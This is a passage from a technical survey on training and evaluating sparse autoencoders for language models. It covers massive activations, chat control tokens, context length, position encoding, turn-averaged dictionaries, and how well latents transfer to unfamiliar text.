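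Several projects rescale each activation separately. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 subtract the average of the activation's entries before rescaling. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from several layers, rescales each token and stores the numbers needed to reverse the rescaling. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, which compared SAEs for GPT-2 small, normalised the inputs to reduce the effect of attention sinks. For saev, a library for training SAEs on vision models, the OSU NLP Group recommends recording activations after the model's own normalisation step. In one case this suppressed an outlier that had dominated the activations, and training then worked normally.

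The disadvantage is that short activations get more weight than before, whether or not they matter more to the model. Length may also carry information that the SAE's latents no longer have to represent.

### Keeping the positions

Researchers can also keep every position and let some latents specialise in the large activations. On Neuronpedia, one latent from an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is automatically labelled "bos" (beginning of sequence). A single latent like this would take up very little of the SAE's capacity, but training may produce many instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that together reconstructed PC1 and fired almost only on the start token, and only 3% of them recurred across seeds.

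Initializing one latent of a GPT-2 SAE along PC1 reduced the typical number of latents representing PC1 from 65 to one. More of the top 50 latents then recurred, but the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

They got better results with a method they call bypass, which subtracts each activation's component along PC1, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. The SAE then doesn't have to use latents on PC1, and the language model still receives the signal that its attention sinks depend on. The table compares bypass with two of the other remedies, measured on all tokens. "Unexplained" is the share of variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and "loss" is the language model's loss with the reconstruction in place.

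| Treatment | GPT-2: unexplained | GPT-2: loss | Qwen2.5 7B: unexplained | Qwen2.5 7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 4.11 | 32.3% | 2.50 |
| Filter by norm during training | Over 100% | 5.32 | Over 100% | 2.87 |
| Centre and rescale each activation | 13.8% | 4.13 | 47.4% | 2.66 |
| Bypass PC1 | 13.4% | 4.12 | 20.2% | 2.47 |

The comparison is unfair to filtering, since a filtered SAE isn't meant for the largest activations. On ordinary tokens, filtering reduced unexplained variance from 13.6% to 13.4% for GPT-2 but raised it from 27.8% to 34.3% for Qwen. Bypass helped Qwen a lot and GPT-2 only a little. All these SAEs were trained on just 5 million distinct activations from short Wikipedia passages, where massive activations make up an unusually large share of the variance. The differences would probably be smaller with 1,024-token windows.

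There is less evidence on dead latents. *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost none of its latents were dead at the end of training, but it credits an extra loss term for this, so the effect of filtering is unclear. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on DINOv2, an image model, every latent stayed active, whether or not the model had been changed to largely remove its massive activations.

Someone using an existing dictionary can avoid misleading latents without retraining it. Delisle and Tan excluded latents noticeably aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. This removed at most 4% of the live latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds.

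### What the released suites do

The public suites handle large activations differently. The last column shows the ratio of unexplained variance outside PC1 to total unexplained variance, as measured by Delisle and Tan. A ratio of 1 means the usual score is accurate.

| Suite | Treatment | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Drops start, end and padding tokens; one fixed scaling factor | 1.05 |
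| Llama Scope | Drops start, end and padding tokens | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Centre and rescale each activation | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Largely as Gemma Scope | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope | Filters by norm | 98.8 on all tokens; about 1.03 in early and middle layers after filtering |

The ratio for OpenAI's SAEs applies to rescaled activations, and for the same GPT-2 dictionary it is 10.9 on the original activations. Gemma Scope 2 has a ratio of about 2 even though it uses nearly the same rules as Gemma Scope, perhaps because Gemma 3 has massive activations on other tokens. A rule that suits one generation of a model may therefore need checking on the next.

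### Chat control tokens

Tokenizers often classify both the start token and the markers in a chat template, called control tokens, as special tokens, but their activations can contain very different information. Nothing comes before the start token, so its activation is the same in every passage, and an SAE can skip it without missing anything about the text. The activation on a control token after the user's message can contain information from the whole message.

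The markers just before the reply are especially useful to an auditor, because the model must use the request there to predict how its reply begins. The clearest refusal latents in the SAE trained on chat text fired at these markers. If a 400-token conversation has six special tokens, removing them would discard only 1.5% of the activations, but these would include every activation at the position where researchers measure the refusal direction.

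Listing the tokens to exclude is therefore safer than excluding every token the tokenizer marks as special. McDougall and colleagues exclude padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens when evaluating Gemma Scope 2, but they do not say how they treat turn markers.

Filtering by norm could also remove some turn markers, if they develop massive activations as periods and line breaks sometimes do. Removing those markers might lose less information, because Sun and colleagues found that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector, which leaves little other information for later steps of the network. Researchers can check the norms of the control tokens before choosing a cutoff. To measure the effect of excluding these tokens, they could train two SAEs on the same conversations, one with the tokens and one without, and repeat the refusal test.

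### Using speaker tags consistently

Researchers also have to decide whether the text should contain speaker tags. In their work on detecting prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues found that this choice should match the language model's training data. If the model was trained on conversations with Human and Assistant tags, the SAE's training text and the classifier's training prompts should include them too, and otherwise both should leave them out.

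An SAE whose training data had no tags was never trained to reconstruct the activations on them. Tags can also change the activations on the words that follow. As a result, a classifier might rely on latents that fire for different reasons in training and in use. Consistent tags also mattered for classifiers trained on raw activations, so the problem of mismatched tags isn't specific to SAEs.

In the published comparison, adding tags to the classifier's data improved the latent-based classifier, but the comparison does not isolate how much performance drops when only the SAE's text lacks tags. The advice to avoid tags with a model that never learned them may also be too strict for some purposes. In the refusal experiment on Qwen 1.5, the SAE trained on the base model with chat text did well even though that text was in the chat template. Because Kissane and colleagues put all their training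 text into the template, including the web documents, the result shows that tags need not ruin a base model's dictionary, but it does not show that tags improve it.

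## Context length and token position

Researchers also choose how much text comes before each token. Some language models can read more than 100,000 tokens at once, but researchers often train SAEs on windows of about a thousand tokens or fewer. An SAE may then perform worse on longer inputs, or lack latents for concepts that appear only in longer text.

### Why training windows are short

Short windows take less computation per token because attention heads compare each token with all the earlier ones in its window. Shuffling also works better with short windows, since a buffer of a million activations can hold about 7,800 windows of 128 tokens but only about 30 windows of 32,768.

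In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 64-token windows, even for GPT-4. For Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues cut every document to its first 1,024 tokens, although Llama 3.1 8B can read about 128,000. Galichin and colleagues also used 1,024-token windows for their reasoning model, whose traces can be many times longer.

Truncating documents loses more than splitting them into consecutive windows, because it removes text that tends to come late in a document, such as a paper's conclusions and references.

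### GPT-2 past the training length

Joseph Bloom trained SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small on 128-token windows and released them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The SAEs' reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 0.07 at layer 2 and 0.27 at layer 11.

Researchers then tested these SAEs on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText in windows of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum context length. Up to position 128, L0, squared error and the increase in the model's loss all looked normal. Beyond that, all three rose steeply, so the SAEs used more latents but reconstructed the activations worse. The worst results came from roughly layers 1 to 4, even though early layers had been easier to reconstruct on short text. In the last layers, performance did not degrade until about position 200.

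The same reversal appeared in two tests of predicting a missing word. On Lambada, reconstructions from early layers barely affected accuracy, while those from late layers clearly reduced it. The Children's Book Test has much longer prompts, with 20 sentences before the question. GPT-2 normally answered 41.9% of the questions correctly. It got almost none right with reconstructions from early layers, but kept about two thirds of its usual accuracy with those from later layers.

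The researchers identified context length as the main cause and hoped that longer training windows would fix the problem. A change in activation size was a less likely explanation, because activations on OpenWebText were only slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones. Size may have mattered more on the Children's Book Test, where activations in the middle layers varied widely in size and some of the largest coincided with very poor predictions.

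### Position vectors the SAE has never received

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own vector at the input. An SAE trained on 128-token windows never receives the other 896 position vectors. If $t$ is the token's vector, $v_n$ is the vector for position $n$, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are a latent's encoder weights and offset, then at the input the latent fires at

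$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot t + w_i \cdot v_n + b_i)$$

Suppose $w_i \cdot v_n$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for the first 128 positions, and training sets $b_i$ to −1 so the latent stays off when its token is absent. If $w_i \cdot v_{600}$ is 3, the latent fires at about 2 on almost any token at position 600. If this happens to 1% of 24,576 latents, about 246 extra latents fire there, which raises L0, and each adds an unwanted direction to the reconstruction, which raises the error.

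Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, found this kind of failure in Bloom's SAE for the input layer. About 50 of its latents tracked position. The first few positions had their own latents, while later latents each covered a range of positions. Past position 128, latents for early positions fired again. Latents for particular tokens also became unreliable, such as one that normally fired on arrows like "->" but also fired on the word fragment "leep" late in the text. The reconstruction error was much larger than that of a random vector of similar length.

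Position also affects latents in later layers. The plots in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* show that the average activity of latents in GPT-2 small follows a wave across the 1,024 positions, rising and falling about twice in most layers but four times in layers 1 to 3. GPT-2's position vectors trace a helix, which could produce such a wave. Setting the vectors to zero or shuffling them between positions made the wave disappear. Both changes also worsened the model's predictions, but shuffling keeps the same vectors in use, so its effect is good evidence that their order causes the wave.

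The wave does not show that position vectors cause most of the error in later layers. Activations there have about ten times the norm they have at the input, so a position vector makes up a much smaller part of them. For this reason, one researcher who tested Bloom's SAEs on longer text doubted that position vectors explained the failures beyond the input layer.

### Models that encode position by rotation

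Pythia, Llama and Gemma use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes how RoPE changes attention. Attention heads compare a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, and RoPE first rotates each by an amount that depends on its token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

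$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}k$$

so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens, not on where they are in the text. An SAE for such a model therefore never encounters an unfamiliar position vector added to the activation.

Unlike the GPT-2 SAEs, SAEs for Pythia 70M trained on passages of up to 128 tokens did not break down on longer text. Pythia's use of RoPE may not be the only reason, because the training passages varied in length and the shorter ones had padding before them.

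He, Shu and colleagues tested Llama Scope on 166 long documents cut to 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. In the last 1,024 tokens, squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This degradation levelled off by the end of the window. Part of it may come from the documents, which belonged to a different collection from the training text. The test covers only a sixteenth of the length Llama can read.

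A model that uses RoPE can still compute information about token position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents for Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. On 5,000 windows of 1,024 tokens, they measured how strongly the activation pointed along each latent's direction, and correlated this with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last period. Latents tracking position within a paragraph or sentence were most common before layer 10, while those tracking position in the whole window appeared throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks did not reset the paragraph latents, so these latents seem to follow real paragraphs.

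On texts longer than those used in training, a latent that tracks distance from the start could fire at strengths outside its training range. Position latents can also mislead researchers who compare texts. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the overlap in active latents between samples in different languages grows with sample length. It lists position latents as one possible reason, since they would fire regardless of what the samples mean.

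### Later tokens may need more latents

An activation late in a text may reflect more concepts than an early one, regardless of the position encoding. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the activations at each position occupy and found that the number rises steadily through the text. They also found that up to 80% of an activation's variance lay within the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. For an activation with 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of the variance.

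Ordinary SAEs apply the same sparsity rule at every position. A TopK SAE with K = 50 keeps at most 50 latents whether the model has processed ten tokens or ten thousand. If the number of active concepts grows with context, more of them end up in the reconstruction error. L0 will not show this, because K stays fixed.

Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct and suggested that they contain more features. But the pattern depends on where in the network the activations come from. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that error on the output of the attention heads rose quickly and was nearly flat after 100 tokens. Error for the MLP, the network's other main component, peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. They suspect that attention benefits more from earlier text and that the MLP mostly handles local patterns such as short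 phrases.

Some concepts need long text to appear at all, such as a contradiction between two distant chapters or a user's gradual change of mind. Suppose a concept needs at least $m$ tokens of earlier text and appears on a share $p$ of tokens that have it. If the training text consists of full windows of $n$ tokens, its frequency is

$$p_{train} = p\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

when $n$ is larger than $m$, and zero otherwise. For $m = 1{,}000$, a 1,024-token window reduces the frequency to about 2% of $p$, while a 32,768-token window keeps 97% of it. With 128-token windows the concept never appears, so a wider dictionary can't supply the latent.

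The meaning of other latents may depend on the text. Some frequently firing latents in Gemma's middle layers were active over long stretches about one topic, but the topic differed between texts. For example, one pair of latents with opposite directions separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs moved the model's writing toward the topic each latent had tracked in that passage. A language model judging the results called 2–5% of them unclear when it used examples from the same passage, compared with 53–80% when it used examples from other passages. A researcher who labels such a latent from short, unrelated excerpts would probably miss what it does.

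### Longer windows and evenly sampled positions

Training on longer windows is the most direct remedy, but the groups that found these problems mostly proposed it without testing it. Chughtai and Lau thought fine-tuning on a small amount of longer text might repair the GPT-2 SAE, and He, Shu and colleagues expected the same for Llama Scope. Fine-tuning might quickly fix the errors from unfamiliar positions but take much longer to produce latents for concepts found only in long text.

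To keep the training data varied, researchers could sample only some tokens from each window, as Bricken and colleagues did. This takes a lot of compute with long windows, because keeping 250 tokens from a window of 32,768 means running the model on about 131 tokens for each activation kept.

When documents vary in length, early positions are more common than late ones. If half the documents have 1,000 tokens and half have 10,000, each of the first 1,000 positions appears twice as often as any later one. Sampling positions evenly would correct this, but it would also change the mix of subjects, because the late positions would come only from long documents, such as books and legal files. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers could train two SAEs on the same long documents and sample different positions for each.

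### Averaging activations over a turn

Another approach is to train the SAE on activations averaged over many tokens. An SAE can miss a concept that is weak on each token, even if it lasts a whole passage. With a penalty coefficient of 4, a latent for a concept of strength 1 never fires, because the strength is below half the coefficient. If the concept lasts for all 200 tokens of a reply, averaging keeps its strength at 1, while a word-level feature of strength 10 that appears on only one of those tokens falls to 0.05.

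Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's activations over each reply in LMSYS-Chat-1M and trained a BatchTopK SAE on about 1.6 million of these averages. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE on the 266 million tokens in the same replies. Both had 32,768 latents and a K of 128. A third, nested SAE used half its latents to reconstruct the averages and all of them to reconstruct individual tokens.

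The table shows squared error as a share of the activation's squared length, so always outputting zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on averages | Error on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE doesn't work for individual tokens, so it can't replace an ordinary per-token SAE. To test how well it describes whole replies, the researchers compared the two SAEs' lists of top latents on 2,000 new replies. They ranked the per-token SAE's latents by either their highest or their total activity in the reply. In one test, a language model used the latents' descriptions to pick the right reply out of ten. In another, it judged which of two lists more completely covered a summary of the reply's subject, style and purpose.

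| List of latents | Correct reply identified | Coverage comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, highest activity | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, total activity | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, total activity | 70.6% | 31.5% |

Per-token latents identify a reply better because they often represent its specific words, while turn-averaged latents describe more of its general character. When Qwen wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the turn-averaged list included a latent for wrong answers to such puzzles. The per-token list had latents for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

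The coverage result depends on how the judge is set up. When the researchers started the judge's response with part of an answer, the turn-averaged list won only 49.1% of comparisons. They considered that setup unreliable, and turn averaging won by varying margins in three others. It also scored slightly higher on a measure based on text similarity, with 0.663 compared with 0.647 for the better per-token list.

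Anthropic reports that the improvement extends to turns 150 times longer than the training average. The evidence is two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, which the researchers chose from a pool of around 50. The turn-averaged list included macroeconomics for a financial document, and graphics and AI research for a computer graphics paper. The per-token list missed these topics. These examples suggest that averages over long text remain usable, but they don't show how often the method works. The documents were also standalone texts rather than turns in a conversation.

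Versions of these SAEs trained only on the assistant's replies had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on users' messages. Adding users' messages to the training data reduced that error by 53–63%.

Averaging also makes long conversations easier to trace. Der and colleagues built graphs that estimate how latents in earlier turns and layers affect later ones. Across four layers, a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes with turn averages, compared with 128,000 with individual tokens. In one 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive text, the turn-averaged graph traced the output back to a latent for jailbreak prompts, while the per-token SAE had no such latent. However, the turn-averaged graphs predicted the effects of changing latents less accurately than per-token graphs and explained less of the model's computation.

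In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested averaging on ordinary text instead of conversations. They trained SAEs for Qwen3.5 9B on a billion tokens of the Pile, using either individual tokens or averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Among 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of those trained on averages represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% of those trained on individual tokens. After they removed typical cue words from reasoning text, the averaged SAE still detected 66% of backtracking cases, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The training tokens were the same, so the difference comes from how they were grouped. But the researchers ran the model on each chunk separately, so none of the activations reflected more than 512 tokens of text.

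## How dictionaries perform on text unlike their training text

Besides differing in length, text can be in a different language from an SAE's training data, come from a conversation, or concern a subject that the training data rarely mentions. SAEs usually reconstruct such out-of-distribution text less well. The web and chat dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 each did worse on the other's text, and a dictionary trained on English did worse on Russian. The remedy depends on the cause, which can't be determined from a drop in the score alone.

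### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a dictionary trained on English web text has a latent for contracts, and a lawyer uses it on contracts written in French.

The dictionary may lack a direction for something in the new text, such as a concept specific to French law, and only further training can add one.

The dictionary may instead have the right direction, but the encoder does not activate the latent. Say the contract concept adds 10 to the latent's score, and the latent fires only above 6. If French text also contains a direction that lowers the score by 5, the latent stays off even though the contract direction is present at full strength. An encoder trained on English would not have learned to correct for this. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a high score can also stay off because other latents score higher, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference.

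Finally, the latent may fire but mean something different from what it meant on the training text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a ReLU latent fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary, and that side extends far beyond the region where the training activations lie. Training can place the boundary correctly between contracts and other English web pages and still leave all formal French on the contract side. The GPT-2 latent for arrows that also fired on "leep" late in long texts failed this way.

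### Holding the decoder fixed

To tell a missing direction from a faulty encoder, researchers can keep the decoder and replace the encoder with a search. For each activation, the search looks for the combination of at most $K$ latents that reconstructs it best:

$$\min_{h \ge 0,\; \|h\|_0 \le K} \|x - b_{dec} - W_{dec}\,h\|^2$$

where $\|h\|_0$ is the number of latents in use. If the error falls a lot, the dictionary had suitable directions and the encoder failed to use them.

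The search should also run on the training text, because it usually beats the encoder there too. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that an SAE's encoder, a single linear step followed by a cutoff, is too simple to recover the best sparse code in general. In experiments on synthetic data, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that more complex encoders could recover the true codes better, given enough training.

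These made-up figures for explained variance show how to read the result:

| | Training text | New text, encoder at fault | New text, dictionary at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| Search with the same decoder | 80% | 78% | 60% |

The encoder's score falls by 20 points on the new text whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the drop. The search's score falls by only 2 points if the encoder is the cause, but by 20 if the dictionary is.

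A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the search found the right latents. With tens of thousands of directions available, the search may approximate an activation using unrelated ones, so the lawyer should also check whether it selected the contract latent. The search also can't show that a latent's meaning has changed.

An exact search is impractical for a wide dictionary, so researchers use approximations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses gradient pursuit to compare the dictionaries from different types of SAE independently of their encoders. It treats the result as a practical upper bound on how well any encoder could do.

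Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested SAEs under a change of distribution, using synthetic data with known concepts. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training. In a simple case, the training data pairs concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. They trained several types of SAE, then kept each decoder and replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that improves the code for each activation over many small steps.

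Replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference to how well the sparse autoencoders recovered the concepts, even when FISTA started from the encoder's output. When FISTA used the true directions, however, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, and a classifier on its codes reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. The main problem was therefore the learned dictionaries, whose directions were often far from the true ones.

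This result may not carry over to language models, because every synthetic concept appeared in training, while real text can also contain new ones. The dictionaries were poor on familiar combinations too, so the shift didn't cause the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, where FISTA with its own dictionary gave slightly better classifiers than a TopK SAE (95.8% versus 94.6% accuracy). But that test used familiar kinds of text and changed both the dictionary and the encoder. Running the search with a released decoder on English and Russian text would show whether the dictionary or the encoder fails in a real model.

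### Why L0 drifts on new text

In a JumpReLU SAE, training sets the thresholds so that a chosen number of latents fire per token, on average, on the training text. The thresholds stay fixed after training, so this average, called L0, can change on different text.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive L0 could be to the scale of the latents' scores. If the scores of 32,768 latents followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, a threshold at 2.96 standard deviations would let about 50 fire. If new text made all the scores 10% larger, about 116 would fire, and if it made them 10% smaller, about 16 would. Real scores aren't normally distributed, and latents that fire far above their thresholds are less sensitive, so L0 should usually change less than this.

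A TopK SAE's L0 stays fixed on new text, but its error can grow instead. Suppose K is 50 and each token in the new text has 80 equally strong concepts, with directions at right angles. Even if the dictionary contains all 80 directions, the SAE misses 30 of them, which account for 37.5% of the activation's squared length. If the SAE used thresholds instead of TopK, all 80 latents could fire and the error need not rise.

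L0 and error are therefore more informative together. If L0 rises in an SAE with thresholds but the error stays flat, the text may contain more concepts per token. If both rise, as they did for GPT-2 beyond the training window, latents are probably firing where they shouldn't.

Llama Scope trained TopK SAEs with a K of 50, then replaced the top-K rule with a threshold that lets 50 latents fire on average. The threshold prevents stronger latents from crowding out weaker ones, but it lets L0 vary, and on long documents L0 rose to 55. When 64 of the SAEs were tested on chat conversations, neither L0 nor the increase in the model's loss got noticeably worse, except for the two SAEs at the last layer.

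Later suites provide less evidence. McDougall and colleagues evaluated the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on text like the training text unless they noted otherwise. One of these SAEs scored equally well on medical and general prompts, though very large activations may have inflated both scores. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models, six of them base models, so using most of its dictionaries on a chat model changes the model as well as the text.

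Users can measure the drift by counting how many latents fire on their own text. Delisle and Tan did this for 44 released SAEs, using Wikipedia articles.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

A dictionary can reconstruct new text well and still be of little use if its latents don't track the same concepts in that text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using the concept of answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

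They looked for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the raw activations for the same examples. They then tested both on four other datasets, with these results for the best SQuAD latents at layer 31:

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Latents chosen on SQuAD |
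|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage lacks the answer | About 80% accuracy |
| IDK | A short passage lacks the answer | A few matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with the wrong passage | Poor |
| Equation | The equation contains a variable with no given value | Several did well |
| Celebrity | The question asks the age of an invented person | A few did fairly well |

The linear probe was more accurate on SQuAD, at about 90%. It also did well on the equations but badly on the celebrity questions, where a few latents worked. The conference abstract for *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes the latents' transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the probes.

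When Heindrich and colleagues selected latents separately for each dataset, they always found one with over 80% accuracy, so missing directions don't explain the poor results. These latents were often different from those chosen on SQuAD. The model may not have a single feature for answerability, since detecting an undefined variable and failing to recognise a name could involve quite different features. If so, a latent that looked like "unanswerable question" on SQuAD had a narrower meaning from the start.

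The encoder's thresholds also removed some information. Many relevant latents didn't fire, so the researchers mostly used each latent's score before the threshold. When they used only the values after it, they found fewer useful latents, though some still transferred well.

Several obvious remedies failed to improve transfer. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single latent. Selecting latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer worse, possibly because BoolQ contains only one kind of unanswerable question. The linear probes were unreliable too, because their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot across ten random samples of SQuAD training examples. Rewording the prompt had little effect on either method.

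A researcher with labelled examples from the new setting could find a latent that works there. SQuAD accuracy alone poorly predicted which latents would transfer.

### Probes on shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with raw activations on a wider range of classification tasks, 113 in total. They made or found shifted test data for eight of these tasks. Three of the shifts changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment.

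Logistic regression classifiers trained on raw activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B generally did better on shifted examples than similar classifiers trained on SAE latents. The comparison used 300 shifted examples per task and an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. The SAE classifiers used only the latents that differed most between the two classes. The classifiers on raw activations also had a slight advantage on ordinary test data, so the shift accounts for only part of the gap.

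One explanation is that the SAE classifiers relied on irrelevant latents that happened to fit the training data. To test this, the researchers had a language model describe the top eight latents for three tasks and a second model rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third, identifying politicians, the paper reports a 0.077 increase but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, so the change was probably a decrease. All three changes were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift.

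The latents themselves often failed to transfer. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one.

This alone doesn't show whether the dictionary or the encoder failed. Gemma may represent the French phrase with a different feature, or with the same feature in a form that doesn't reach the latent's threshold. If a search with the decoder fixed selected the "living room" latent for the French text, that would suggest the encoder failed.

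### When latents transfer better

Latents should, in principle, transfer better than raw activations. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in the training examples, a probe on raw activations can succeed by detecting concept 2, but it then fails when only one of the concepts appears. A latent that represents only concept 1 doesn't have this problem. In synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse codes from a well-learned dictionary gave 92% accuracy on withheld combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. The SAEs' codes had no consistent advantage over the probe because the directions the SAEs learned were too inaccurate.

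Results with real models are mixed. Latents did better than raw activations on translated prompts about biological weapons, and a few latents did better on the celebrity questions. With image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers using SAE latents generalised better to unfamiliar images than those using the original embeddings. But raw activations did better on most of the shifted tasks above and on new kinds of harmful request.

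The translated prompts and the "living room" task both changed the language but gave opposite results. Much of the difference probably comes from the latents used. The "living room" latent was tied to an English phrase, while the classifier for biological weapons could combine many latents from a dictionary trained mostly on biology text, probably including some that work in any language.

The choice of baseline may also matter. For the translated prompts, the researchers took the highest value across the tokens for both each latent and each number in the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this is a weak baseline because the individual numbers have no particular meaning. On 60 ordinary datasets, SAE classifiers that used the highest values beat a baseline that used the last token's raw activations 19.6% of the time. When the baseline could also learn which tokens to use,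 that share fell to 8.7%.

Latents can also help when the training labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and had three language models vote on the correct labels. The results differed from about a quarter of the original labels. On those examples, a classifier that used one latent for ungrammatical text did much better than logistic regression on raw activations, probably because it had too few parameters to fit the labelling errors. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the single latent must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences.

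An SAE is therefore most likely to help when it has a latent for the intended concept in both settings and the labelled examples contain a misleading pattern. When the closest latent represents only one form of the concept, a probe on raw activations is probably better.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

Since SAEs tend to reconstruct unfamiliar text badly, a high reconstruction error might be a sign that the latents are unreliable. This idea is older than SAEs for language models. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods mostly for images, describes detectors that flag an input when a model reconstructs it unusually badly. Other detectors encode an image as a sparse combination of parts and flag it if the combination isn't sparse. The equivalent for an SAE with thresholds would be to flag text with an unusually high L0.

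To apply this to a language model, a researcher could measure the error, excluding very large activations, on many passages of held-out training text and flag any new passage whose error exceeds that of 95% of them. The cutoff may need to differ between kinds of text, since even familiar text varies in difficulty, as the scores for Python and mathematics showed.

A low reconstruction error would not show that the latents are reliable. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens with an average relative error of 0.25, and the dictionary lacks a concept that appears on ten of them. If the missing concept raises the error on those ten tokens to 0.45, the passage's average rises only to 0.252. Passages about ordinary subjects probably differ from each other by more than that. The error may not rise at all if a latent fires with a different meaning, because its direction can still help reconstruct the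 activation.

The closest test of such a warning uses images and compares latent activations instead of measuring reconstruction error. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of image classifiers, using photographs from ImageNet. For each new image, they measured the cosine similarity between its latent activations and the average activations for the class the classifier predicted. They averaged this similarity over the layers and flagged images with a low score.

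On eight collections of unfamiliar images, this method gave an average AUROC of 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 26% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34% for the best alternative. It had almost no advantage for ResNet-50, an older type of network. Results also varied widely between collections. For the transformer, AUROC was 0.986 on handwritten digits but 0.726 on the hardest collection.

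The best layer for detecting a shift depended on the kind of shift. Earlier layers were better for unfamiliar textures and corrupted images, while the last layer was better for some other datasets. Monitoring one SAE at one layer could therefore miss a shift that is obvious at another layer.

The method would need changes for language models, which don't sort text into a fixed set of classes. It also tests whether an image is unfamiliar, not whether the latents have kept their meanings. To test the latter, researchers could take a set of latents with known labels, measure how accurate the labels are on many kinds of text, and check whether accuracy falls as reconstruction error rises.
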